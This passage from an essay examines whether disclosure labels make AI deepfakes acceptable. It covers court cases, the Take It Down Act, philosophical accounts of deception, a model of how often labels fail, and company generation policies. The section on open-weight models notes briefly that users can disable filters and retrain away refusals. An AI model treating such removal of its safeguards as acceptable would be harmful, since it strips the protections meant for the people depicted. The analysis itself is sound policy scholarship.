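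California appealed in September 2025. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*, a page by lawyers on Kohls's side, the state filed its opening brief in January 2026 and the challengers answered in March. The arguments described there concern AB 2655, and the court might decide that law's fate under Section 230 alone, without ruling on how large a label a state can require a satirist to use. Kohls and Mary Franson, a Minnesota legislator, have also brought a similar case in her state.

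### Labelled fakes under the Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, a US federal law signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The act covers AI-made images, which it calls digital forgeries, if they are "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction" of the individual "when viewed as a whole by a reasonable person".

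The definition does not mention labels, so a defendant could try to use one as a defense. Someone who printed "AI-generated" across a fake nude could argue that a reasonable person viewing the whole image, including the words, would know it wasn't authentic. The argument is weaker if the label appears only in the post's caption, since a caption is not part of the image.

The law is probably better read as comparing the depiction of the person with a real one. A fake nude with a caption across it still looks exactly like a photograph of that person's body, as a real photograph would with the same caption. This reading also fits the law's purpose. When the person depicted is an adult, the offence of publishing a forgery requires that the publisher intended harm or that the image caused it, and the harm can be psychological. People can suffer that harm even when every viewer knows the image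 is fake.

Congress could have removed the doubt by using wording from the DEFIANCE Act, a bill the Senate passed in 2024 to let victims sue. That bill used nearly the same definition but added that an image counts as a forgery whether or not it is labeled as inauthentic. A defendant could argue that Congress left those words out of the Take It Down Act for a reason, while a prosecutor could answer that they only spell out what "indistinguishable" already meant.

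### Tests of presence and tests of effect

These laws differ most in what they would do with a label that is present but doesn't work.

| Law | What it asks about the label | A label that is present but easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, providers | Does the file carry marks that software can detect? | Complies, since viewers need not see the marks |
| AI Act, deployers | Can people easily notice and understand it? | Breaks the rule |
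| FTC deception test | Are reasonable consumers still likely to be misled? | Does not save the advertisement |
| California's AB 2839 (struck down) | Does it use the required words and format? | Would lose the exemption if too small |
| Take It Down Act | Probably nothing | Makes no difference |

The provider's duty under the AI Act and California's exemption both depend on whether the label is present, although California also prescribed its size. The FTC considers the label's effect. The AI Act's rule for deployers falls between these because it covers only some of the six steps that a label has to pass. It requires that the app display the label and that viewers be able to notice and understand it, but not that they stop believing the fake. A deployer therefore complies even if its prominent label leaves half the audience thinking that the mayor took a bribe.

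A rule that only requires a label to be present gives satirists certainty, because they can check their own label before they post. It also lets a campaign take credit for a disclosure that most voters miss. A rule based on the label's effect on viewers deals with that campaign much better, but it leaves an honest satirist guessing how strangers will react. American law accepts that uncertainty for sellers but largely refuses to impose it on political satirists.

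Neither kind of test deals well with a label that disappears later. A satirist who properly labelled the mayor clip has met the deployer's duty, and the stranger who cropped the label off was never under that duty. A real mayor may still be able to sue the stranger for defamation, provided someone can identify the stranger.

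## Whether disclosure removes the moral wrong of deceiving

A satirist who stays within the law can still wrong the people who watch the mayor clip or, if the mayor is real, the man it shows. The moral case for accepting a labelled fake goes roughly like this:

1. Deceiving people is wrong because it gives them a false belief they never agreed to.
2. Anyone who publishes a disclosed fake tells the audience the truth about it.
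3. So publishing a disclosed fake deceives nobody.

A rule that permits disclosed fakes also needs the further assumption that deception is the only thing wrong with a fake.

A conjuror doesn't wrong an audience that has paid to be fooled, because the audience has agreed to it. The satirist's regular followers are in much the same position. But a stranger who comes across the clip among news and friends' photos hasn't agreed to be fooled.

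### Whether deceiving requires intent

If deceiving requires intent, the argument's conclusion holds for a satirist who labels the clip in good faith, but only because the satirist doesn't intend to deceive anyone. If people can deceive by accident, the conclusion is false whenever a viewer misses the label and believes the clip.

Philosophers disagree about whether deceiving requires intent, but the answer matters less to the moral question than it might seem. If deception is wrong because of the false belief, a viewer who believes the confession has the same complaint whatever the satirist intended. Intent mainly affects how much the satirist is to blame. The clearest position is probably that deceiving requires intent, but that a maker can also wrong viewers by carelessly misleading them.

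A maker can also form the intent to deceive after publishing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan count letting someone keep a false belief as a way of deceiving them. Suppose the satirist reads forty comments from people who think the confession is real, and leaves them uncorrected because angry viewers share more. On their account, the satirist is now deceiving those forty people, even though the label is still on the clip. The traditional definition wouldn't count this as deception, because it requires the deceiver to cause the belief.

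### A true label and a false belief

People often watch a video without seeing its label, because platforms drop labels and many viewers overlook the ones that remain. So when a satirist labels a video, the premise that the publisher tells the audience the truth holds only for the viewers who notice the label.

People can read a true label and still form a false belief. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary truthfully answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, but she went on a date with him the night before. Philosophers call such a remark a palter.

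The label "AI-generated" can also be a palter, a true statement used to mislead, because it leaves open whether the mayor in a fake video really confessed. A campaign that chose it over "this never happened" for that reason would be trying to deceive people with an accurate label. A satirist who chose the same words without thinking would not be trying to deceive anyone, though some viewers might form the same false belief.

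A publisher can also use a disclosure to make a fake more convincing. In the encyclopedia's example, a con artist in a shabby bar jokes that he is a billionaire, hoping his listener will think he is joking to hide the fact that he really is one. Similarly, a campaign could caption its fake "Totally made up, of course" in a tone that suggests to supporters that it is real.

### Believing that the label will work

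Flattery and Miller (2024), in *Deepfakes and Dishonesty*, ask when publishing a deepfake is dishonest. On the account they use, people act dishonestly when they intentionally distort the facts as they see them, in a setting they understand to be factual. Someone who publishes a deepfake with a disclosure is probably honest if they add it to prevent deception and believe it will work on people of sound mind. They are not honest if they add it only to stay out of trouble while hoping to fool somebody, or if they add it sincerely but expect many viewers to be fooled anyway.

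A satirist who knows how often viewers overlook small labels will struggle to meet this standard. Flattery similarly argues in *How to Be Dishonest with Deepfakes* (Blog of the APA, 2025) that publishers know many viewers won't see notices on packaging, in closing credits or on a streaming service's title page. Flattery thinks a prominent notice on screen throughout the faked scenes would be enough, but that almost nobody would use one because it would spoil the film.

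However, the standard oddly treats two satirists differently when they post the same clip with the same label. One who has never wondered whether anyone reads labels can sincerely believe that this one will work, and so counts as honest, while a better-informed satirist does not. Flattery's blog post partly addresses this by defining the audience as the people a maker "reasonably foresees" will be in it, but the test still depends on what the maker intends.

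The standard may also be too demanding. A doctor who prescribes a drug that helps four patients in ten is still trying to cure all ten. A satirist can likewise try to inform everyone by using the best label available, while expecting to fail with some. It seems more dishonest to choose a weak label when a better one would have been easy to use.

A dishonest act is not always wrong. Flattery and Miller give the example of families who hid Jews from the Nazis and lied to the Gestapo about it. They treat dishonesty as a strong reason against publishing a deepfake, but one that a good enough purpose could outweigh.

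### When somebody else removes the label

The strongest defence of the satirist is that cropped copies do deceive people, but whoever cropped them is to blame. That person knows the clip is fake and freely removes the words that would have stopped viewers from believing it. *Deepfakes at face value* (Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes a similar defence of deepfakes made to teach people about the technology. On this defence, if someone cuts a clearly marked example out of the lesson and circulates it, the wrong is distributing the edited clip, not making the original.

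By the same principle, authors are not to blame when others misquote them. If people had to answer for every dishonest use of their work, nobody could safely publish a joke or a hypothetical example. Whoever crops out the label arguably wrongs the satirist too, by making them the source of a deception they tried to prevent.

The defence is right that the cropper is to blame, but this doesn't clear the satirist, because one person can be fully to blame for a wrong while another is partly to blame. If a locksmith leaves a customer's key on the shop counter with the address attached, and a thief uses it, the thief is fully to blame for the burglary, but the locksmith is also partly to blame for being careless.

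Flattery and Miller argue that a maker who can easily foresee that the label will be cropped out may be dishonest from the start. They contrast this with telling a fishing story to Xavier, a friend known to exaggerate. Xavier will probably pass on a distorted version, but the storyteller never intended the story for Xavier's listeners, so telling him was at worst unwise. When somebody posts a video for the general public, the intended audience includes the people who later see a cropped copy.

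This argument works well against a maker who wants the clip to spread by any route. It is weaker against a satirist who wants people to watch it on one channel and asks platforms to take down copies. That satirist meant the clip for anyone who visited the channel, a large audience that doesn't include everyone a stranger might send a copy to.

### Rare, common and nearly certain removal

The satirist should take more precautions when the label is more likely to be removed. That likelihood depends partly on how many people share the clip. Suppose each person who reposts it has a 1 per cent chance of cropping out the label, independently of the others. With 10 reposts, the chance that at least one copy loses its label is about 10 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰). With 100 reposts it is 63 per cent, and with 500 it is more than 99 per cent. So even if few people who share a popular clip remove the label,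 at least one unlabelled copy is almost certain to appear.

One cropped copy may reach almost nobody, so the satirist should also consider how many people the copies would mislead. Suppose that cropped copies, if they spread, would reach 100,000 people, a fifth of whom would believe the confession. The table compares three probabilities that the copies spread and shows the benefit of a precaution that halves each one. All figures are invented.

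| Chance that cropped copies spread | Expected number of people misled | Reduction from the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (rare) | 200 | 100 |
| 40% (common) | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| 95% (nearly certain) | 19,000 | 9,500 |

A satirist who uses a clear label has done enough when labels are rarely removed, and anyone who crops the label out is to blame for the unlabeled copy. But if removal is common, the satirist is careless to skip an easy precaution, such as putting the label across the middle of the frame, where nobody can crop it out without ruining the picture.

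When a label is nearly certain to be removed, a satirist who publishes a fake clip should assume that a large audience will see it without the label. If it would be wrong to show those people an unlabelled fake, the label on the original does little to justify publishing it. The satirist is still less to blame than a swindler who posts a labelled fake and counts on supporters to crop out the label. The swindler intends to deceive, which makes the act wrong even if the label is unlikely to be removed.

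The possible harm matters as much as the number of people deceived. Little harm may follow if 19,000 people briefly believe that an unidentified mayor took a bribe, but the same false belief about a real candidate could decide an election if they held it the day before the vote.

Holding makers responsible for foreseeable removal could, however, let dishonest people block satire. If swindlers reliably cropped the labels off fakes of one official, satirists might feel obliged to leave that official alone. But they could still make clips too absurd to need a label. Flattery and Miller's example is an unlabeled viral video of Steve Buscemi's face on Jennifer Lawrence's body, which was obviously fake. Similarly, a satirist could show the mayor accepting his bribe in live geese. This would ruin a deadpan joke, which is a real loss, but the satirist could still mock the official.

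A disclosure in the script is less reliable. In 2018, a Flemish socialist party released a crude fake of Donald Trump that ended with him calling climate change fake, "just like this video". *Deepfakes, Deep Harms* (Rini and Cohen, 2022) cites a press report that some commenters on the party's Facebook page apparently hadn't realised the video was fake. Anyone who wanted to deceive people could also have cut the last line.

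### Wrongs that need no false belief

A fake can also wrong the person it depicts even if nobody believes it. Rini and Cohen call one such wrong illocutionary harm, which means illegitimately forcing people to say something they would rather not say. They retell a legend, which they consider almost certainly untrue, in which Lyndon Johnson tells an aide to spread a rumour that an opponent had sex with pigs. Johnson doesn't expect anyone to believe the rumour, but he wants to make the opponent deny it.

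A labelled fake confession could push a real mayor into denying a crime that nobody thought he had committed. Comedians might repeat the joke and opponents might bring props to his rallies until he called a press conference to deny it. Rini and Cohen accept that rumours and edited videos can do this too, but think deepfakes make it much easier. A label that stays on the clip probably helps a little, because a serious reporter has less reason to ask about an obvious joke. It would not prevent all the damage to the mayor's reputation, since some viewers hold a confession against a person even after accepting that it is fake.

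De Ruiter (2021), in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, argues that the distinctive wrong of deepfakes is showing people realistically in ways they would object to. Our faces and voices are central to how others know us and how we see ourselves. One woman whose face somebody had put into a pornographic video described desperately wanting to say, "That's not me!" De Ruiter accepts that an explicit warning can prevent deception, but separately requires the person's consent and the absence of malice.

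To show that a label and consent are not enough, de Ruiter imagines an extremist politician whose team, with his consent, secretly orders a fake recording of him attacking a minority. The team makes it clearly recognisable as a fake so that he can disown the words, but they hope it will raise ethnic tensions and win him votes. Listeners may be mistaken about who ordered the recording, but stirring up hatred would be wrong even if they knew.

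Kirkpatrick holds that making a pornographic deepfake of someone without permission wrongs them, even if nobody else can ever see it. He compares a deepfake that accurately copies a scene an actor really performed to a forged cheque. If you owe someone £50 and they forge your signature on a cheque for that amount, they have still taken a decision that was yours to make. Kirkpatrick admits that some people don't share his intuition about private fakes. For people who share it, a label doesn't remove the wrong, because it doesn't supply the missing permission.

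These views create a problem for satire. If a fake is wrong whenever the person shown would object, nearly all realistic satire of officials is wrong, and the most corrupt officials may object most strongly. Kirkpatrick's distinction between drawing a person and using their face and voice as raw material for an AI system protects cartoonists but not satirists who use video generators.

A defender of satire could reply that the public's interest in mocking powerful people sometimes outweighs an official's claim over his own face. That is plausible for a joke about bribery, but not for a sexual scene. On this view, the value of the mockery justifies using the official's face, and the satirist needs the label only to avoid deceiving people.

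An AI-generated confession by an imaginary mayor avoids the problem of depicting someone without permission and leaving them to deny the confession, as long as the generator hasn't given the mayor a real person's face.

### Four fictions compared

Suppose an impressionist on stage plays a real mayor confessing to a bribe. The audience knows from the setting that the confession is an act. Even if a spectator posted a video of the performance without explanation, it would show a performer who only resembles the mayor.

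If a novelist puts the same confession in a book, the words "a novel" on the cover act as a label, but anyone can photograph a page and leave out the cover. Still, a page of dialogue doesn't look like a recording of the mayor, so a reader who sees it alone has little reason to treat it as evidence. The reader might still be misled about background facts, since people expect a novel about real places to get some things right.

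In a labelled AI video of the confession, unlike in the stage act, viewers see and hear what seems to be the mayor himself. Without the label, the video looks like evidence of a crime, so the label has to prevent a mistake that is unlikely in a theatre or on a printed page. The mayor also has a stronger complaint about the use of his likeness, even if every viewer reads the label.

Suppose somebody attaches an equally prominent label to a fake emergency alert saying that a dam has burst. No real person appears in the alert, but anyone who believes it has to act at once. If 100,000 people receive it and 95 per cent read the label in time, the other 5,000 may still run for their cars, and some could be hurt before anyone corrects the mistake. It is hard to think of a joke that would justify that risk. Some of the people who did read the label may also be slower to leave when a dam really does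 burst.

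## How model policies could allow for labels that fail

A company has to decide whether its model may make the mayor clip or the fake dam alert when a user asks for it. Nobody has published or labelled anything at that point, so a rule that depends on disclosure relies on a guess about what will happen later.

### What a model can know at generation

The model has the user's request, any uploaded files, the earlier conversation and any purpose the user states. The company can also check the account's history. This information doesn't usually show where the user will publish the fake, who will see it or whether anyone will remove its label.

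Whether the output deceives anyone often depends on those unknown facts. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) gives the example of a protest scene that could appear in a drama or in a post that presents it as news. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), some deceptive content is "highly contextual and not easily detectable by classifiers", so the company relied on provenance marks to reduce the remaining risk, though deceivers can strip these marks.

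AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* makes a similar argument about phishing. A phishing email is an ordinary email with a malicious link, and the model that writes the email has no access to what is behind the link. To avoid writing any phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write emails at all.

The user's stated purpose doesn't help much because, as Wybitul (2025) points out in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, people can easily invent the context they type into a prompt. A user who writes "This is a comedy sketch and I'll label it" may be telling the truth, but a scammer can type the same sentence.

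A disclosure condition therefore relies on the user's promise to label the output. Voice-cloning companies have relied on similar promises about consent. *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (IT Brew, 2025) reports that four of the six tools Consumer Reports tested required only a ticked box or a similar statement that the user had the right to clone the voice. A promise to label is even weaker, because consent is already given or not when the user ticks the box, while a label's survival depends on strangers who made no promise.

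Such promises still have some value. Klyman, in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, argues that most users are not bad actors and may follow a clear rule even if nobody enforces it. It is hard for outsiders to judge how well companies enforce their rules. Klyman reports that in 2023 only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced them.

A company can also learn more after output is published. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* describes internal search tools that could trace a video back to Sora, which OpenAI closed in April 2026. AI Snake Oil adds that investigators can judge an account with hundreds of requests more easily than a model can judge one request. Such investigations may stop a swindler's next fake, but only after the first has reached its audience.

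### Open-weight models

None of this works well for open-weight models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download and run. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers generally can't monitor how people use these models or recall copies once they have spread. Users can switch off any filter that comes with the model, and can retrain the model to remove its built-in refusals.

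When OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, it kept the model on its own servers, filtered requests and outputs, and suspended suspicious accounts. Stability AI released the weights of its own generator, Stable Diffusion, the same year, with a licence and an easily disabled filter. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence that anyone had used DALL-E 2 to make sexual fakes of individuals at scale, while versions of Stable Diffusion became effective tools for it. The paper calls usage terms "effectively unenforceable for an open-weight model". The comparison is imperfect because Stable Diffusion's training data also contained much more sexual material.

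Watermarks have the same problem when a separate program adds them, because the user can skip that program. *OpenMarkX* (2025) describes how a developer can train the signal into a text model's weights, so that ordinary use of the model produces marked text. That makes the mark harder to leave out, but readers still need a detector to see it.

A strict rule at one company can therefore send determined deceivers to an open model. It may still prevent some harm, because people who would type one sentence into an app to fake a confession may not bother to install and configure their own model. Kamachee and colleagues similarly conclude that friction reduces harm even when it can't prevent all of it.

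### How many viewers a label leaves deceived

How much a policy should allow for failed labels depends on how often labels fail. Let *d* be the share of viewers a fake would deceive without a label. Let *a* be the chance their copy has a label attached, *v* the chance the label is visible without a click, *n* the chance they notice it, and *b* the chance it then corrects their belief. If these chances are independent, the label works with probability *avnb*, and the share of viewers still deceived is *d*(1 − *avnb*).

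The table compares an ordinary platform label with a durable one that the generator builds into the picture.

| Input | Ordinary label | Durable label | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| *d*: deceived without a label | 0.40 | 0.40 | Measured |
| *a*: attached | 0.33 | 0.95 | Measured; illustrative |
| *v*: visible | 0.80 | 1.00 | Rounded from measurements; true by design |
| *n*: noticed | 0.50 | 0.80 | Illustrative |
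| *b*: effective | 0.50 | 0.60 | Illustrative |
| Still deceived | 37% | 22% | Calculated |

The ordinary label corrects about 7 per cent of the people the fake would otherwise deceive (0.33 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.50 ≈ 0.07), and the durable label corrects about 46 per cent.

The value of *d* comes from *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), in which three reviewers judged each of about 16,000 AI-made videos. They correctly identified the videos as AI-made 60.3 per cent of the time. The remaining 39.7 per cent includes answers of "uncertain", so it overstates how often the videos fooled them. But the reviewers knew they were looking for fakes, so they were more alert than people scrolling through a feed.

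Other fakes give very different values of *d*. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, asked 87 people to sort real clips from AI-made ones. Participants recognised 79 per cent of the clips animated from a still image but only 43 per cent of those generated from a written description, which puts *d* at 0.57 for the second kind. At that value, the ordinary label would leave 53 per cent of viewers deceived and the durable one 31 per cent. The audience also matters. Spearing and colleagues found that their deepfake witness did more damage in an Indian accent than in a British one, and suggest that their British participants may have been better at detecting a fake in a familiar accent.

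The audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues gives *a*, the share of deepfakes in its risk sample that had a platform label, and a rough figure for *v*, the share of labels visible without a click. The nearest measurement for *n* is that about four in ten students looked at advertising labels in a mock Facebook feed, so 0.50 may be too high.

The right value of *b* depends on what "deceived" means. The specific warning in Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment cut reliance on the fake confession by almost half, so 0.50 is reasonable if deceived people are those who treat the fake as evidence. But *d* counts people who didn't realise that AI made the video, and labels correct that mistake much more often. If *b* were 0.90, the durable label would leave only 13 per cent deceived, but the ordinary label would still leave 35 per cent because so few viewers would see it.

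Of the four inputs, how often the label is attached (*a*) has the largest effect. If *a* alone rose from 0.33 to the durable label's 0.95, the ordinary label would leave 32 per cent of viewers deceived. Improving any one of the other inputs to its value for the durable label would leave 36 or 37 per cent deceived. The value of 0.95 holds only if hardly anyone crops or edits out the durable label. If removal cut *a* to 0.50, the durable label would leave 30 per cent deceived.

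### When the steps depend on each other

The calculation multiplies averages from different studies, which is correct only if the steps are independent. They probably aren't, because people who want to deceive both make convincing fakes and remove the labels.

Suppose half of all viewings are of convincing fakes that would deceive 60 per cent of viewers and keep a label 10 per cent of the time. The other half are of fakes that would deceive 20 per cent and keep a label 56 per cent of the time. The average deception rate is still 0.40 and the average chance of keeping a label is still 0.33, but the ordinary label now leaves 38.3 per cent of viewers deceived instead of 37.4. Its benefit falls by about a third, from 2.6 percentage points to 1.7. The benefit shrinks further if the people who notice labels would mostly have doubted the clip anyway.

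Correlation between the steps can also make labels more effective than the estimate suggests. A large, clearly worded label is easier both to notice and to understand. If half of all labels had a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at each of these two steps and the other half had a 10 per cent chance, the average for each step would still be 0.50. But both steps would succeed 41 per cent of the time instead of 25, and the ordinary label would leave about 36 per cent of viewers deceived.

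The audit also counted posts, but the formula uses the share of views. If one unlabelled fake reaches eight million people, good labels on fifty obscure ones hardly affect the total.

### What each policy would prevent and cost

A company can respond to these failures in at least seven ways, and most can work together.

| Policy | What it prevents | Cost to satire and film | Cost to teaching and research |
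|---|---|---|---|
| User promises to disclose | Careless omissions | Very little | Very little |
| Provider marks the output | Omissions by the user, if platforms read the marks | Little for hidden marks; visible logos spoil shots | Little |
| Disclosure built into the picture or speech | Overlooked labels and casual cropping | High for realistic scenes and deadpan jokes | Moderate |
| Only output that would not mislead unlabelled | Most deception after a label is lost | Very high for realistic work | High for lessons and experiments that need convincing fakes |
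| Consent of the person depicted | Fakes of people who object | High for satire of officials and films about real people | Moderate for history lessons |
| Flat bans for elections, fraud and sexual imagery | Some of the worst harms, with or without a label | High for election satire | Some wrongly refused requests |
| Wider access for verified users | Some anonymous misuse and unnecessary refusals | Loss of anonymity | Paperwork and unequal access |

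Marks that the provider applies don't depend on the user's honesty, but companies were slow to adopt them. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators before the EU's marking duty began, and found adequate watermarking in 38 per cent and adequate deepfake labelling in 8 per cent. OpenAI let paying users of the 2024 version of Sora download videos without the visible watermark after artists complained that it got in the way of their work, though the files kept their signed metadata.

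Schneier on Security's *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* proposes building the disclosure into speech. Companies would pass every AI voice through a ring modulator, which gave the Daleks in *Doctor Who* their metallic buzz, at a standard frequency of perhaps 30 to 80 hertz. Listeners could hear the effect within a second, in any language, and still understand the words. The article acknowledges that scammers won't comply. Audio software could probably remove much of a mild effect, and film-makers who use AI for dubbing could hardly accept it, because every character would sound like a robot.

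The fourth policy prohibits fakes that would mislead people if their labels disappeared. It handles lost labels best because it doesn't rely on them. It would allow a cartoon of a mayor accepting a bribe in live geese, but not a photorealistic confession. But it would have prevented a company's model from making the convincing fakes that Clark and Lewandowsky needed for their experiments. A model can also misjudge what would fool people, especially those who don't speak a joke's language or share its politics.

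Requiring consent works only if the company checks that people have given it. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* recommends a technical mechanism to confirm that speakers agree to have their voices cloned. When OpenAI launched Sora 2, it blocked the likenesses of real people unless they had opted in through the app. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely*, the company later let users animate photos of family and friends if they stated that they had permission, without requiring proof, but it applied stricter filters to those videos and always watermarked them.

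Flat bans are easiest to justify when almost any example does harm. AI Snake Oil treats sexual imagery of children this way. It is less certain about intimate imagery of adults, since a model can't tell whether the person shown consented, but considers refusing all of it a worthwhile tradeoff. Fraud is different because a ban on it applies to a purpose, which the model often can't identify.

Bans also block acceptable requests. In OpenAI's tests of Sora 2, the safety system blocked 95.5 per cent of political persuasion content that broke the rules and let through 98.7 per cent of acceptable content in that category. If 100 of every 10,000 political requests broke the rules, the system would correctly block about 96 and wrongly block about 130 others, so more than half of the blocked requests would have been acceptable. The tests used deliberately difficult prompts, so error rates in everyday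 use may well be lower.

Verification could reduce the number of honest users a model refuses. Wybitul proposes that a model refuse ambiguous requests by default but answer users whose identity or qualifications the company has checked. If the company requires checks only for requests it would otherwise refuse, honest users are no worse off than before. Wybitul estimates that a basic identity check costs under $2, but warns about surveillance, data leaks and the exclusion of people in countries without the right certificates.

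Wybitul's examples come from biology, where laboratories already have safety certificates. Similarly, Anthropic offers verified users adjusted safeguards in cybersecurity and the life sciences, and OpenAI grants specific partners exceptions case by case. A film studio or university could fit into such a scheme fairly easily, but a satirist has no certificate, and one who mocks a vindictive official may have good reasons not to provide identification. Verification also doesn't stop people from removing a clip's label, though it makes the original maker easier to find.

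### Three requests

The satirist's request for a clip of an imaginary mayor names no real person or town, and that is most of the information the model needs. The satirist's promise to disclose, together with a mark from the provider, seems enough. The model could also suggest putting "Satire: this mayor does not exist" in the picture, so that a reposter would have to edit the video to remove it.

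If the mayor is real, the promise is too weak, because some viewers hold a fake confession against a person even after accepting that it is fake. A consent rule would prevent that harm, but it would also let the mayor veto the joke. It may be better to require consent only for realistic versions and allow the geese without it. In the weeks before the mayor's re-election, a company could refuse the realistic version even to verified users.

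Suppose a user wants a voice message in which his sister, crying, tells their father that she needs bail money. He says it's a prank and promises that the message will end with "This voice is AI-generated". The father may send the money before he hears the last line, and a scammer would cut that line. A hidden watermark would not help a man listening on his phone, but the ring modulator might, since it affects every word.

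Checking the sister's consent would stop a stranger from cloning her voice, but if she agrees to the prank, the father is still deceived. The model can't distinguish the prank from a scam, but it can detect the combination of a cloned relative's voice, an emergency and a request for money. Refusing on those grounds means losing only a prank, and a film-maker who needs the same scene can use an invented voice.

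Finally, suppose a user asks for a realistic news article reporting that a named bank has stopped withdrawals, with "This article is fictional" at the bottom. Anyone who copies only the first two paragraphs loses the disclaimer, probably without meaning to deceive. Consent rules written for faces and voices don't cover a bank, and text watermarks work badly on short passages. The best test is again whether the article would mislead people without its last line, and this one would. The model could offer to use an invented bank and put a joke in the headline and every paragraph, which would suit most satirists and many media-literacy teachers.

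Refusing the article would prevent less harm than refusing the voice message, because anyone can type a false report without AI, but few people can imitate the voice of a stranger's sister. AI Snake Oil recommends judging restrictions by the risk a model adds to existing tools. It also notes that people can mislead with accurate text. A scammer could ask for a truthful summary of an old banking crisis and post it as today's news, and a rule about fictional articles would not cover that request.

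### Where a plain disclosure condition is enough

In all three cases the model can't determine whether the label will survive, but the request often contains much of the information needed to judge the harm if it fails: whether the fake names a real person or institution, whether it is sexual, and whether people who believe it would have to act quickly or spend money. A policy could accept a promise to disclose when a failed label would do little harm, and require stronger protection as the likely harm grows.

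The case for a plain condition at the low end is quite strong. In the estimate above, a durable label would keep about 15,600 of every 100,000 viewers from being deceived by the video. If the video shows an imaginary mayor, those viewers would otherwise believe for a while that some official took a bribe. Preventing that hardly justifies a label that spoils the joke for everyone. If the video instead shows a real bank failing, then without the label those viewers might rush to withdraw their savings.

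Stricter rules also mainly restrict honest users, since determined deceivers can lie about their purpose or switch to an open-weight model. Klyman warns that enforcement may require close monitoring that threatens users' privacy, or lead models to refuse more legitimate requests. Simply requiring users to label the output avoids most of these problems. It also makes it clear to well-meaning people what they should do, and gives the company a clear reason to act against an account that repeatedly posts unlabelled fakes.

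Some harmful requests will look harmless, because a user can describe a real mayor without naming him, or add the name of a real town after the model has made the clip. The provider's marks are an easy precaution, since they help investigators trace the clip if nobody has removed them. A company can also reconsider when it receives a complaint, but some complaints may be false. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* warns that people may misuse reporting tools by alleging that genuine content is a deepfake, and a mayor who really did take a bribe would have reason to do so.
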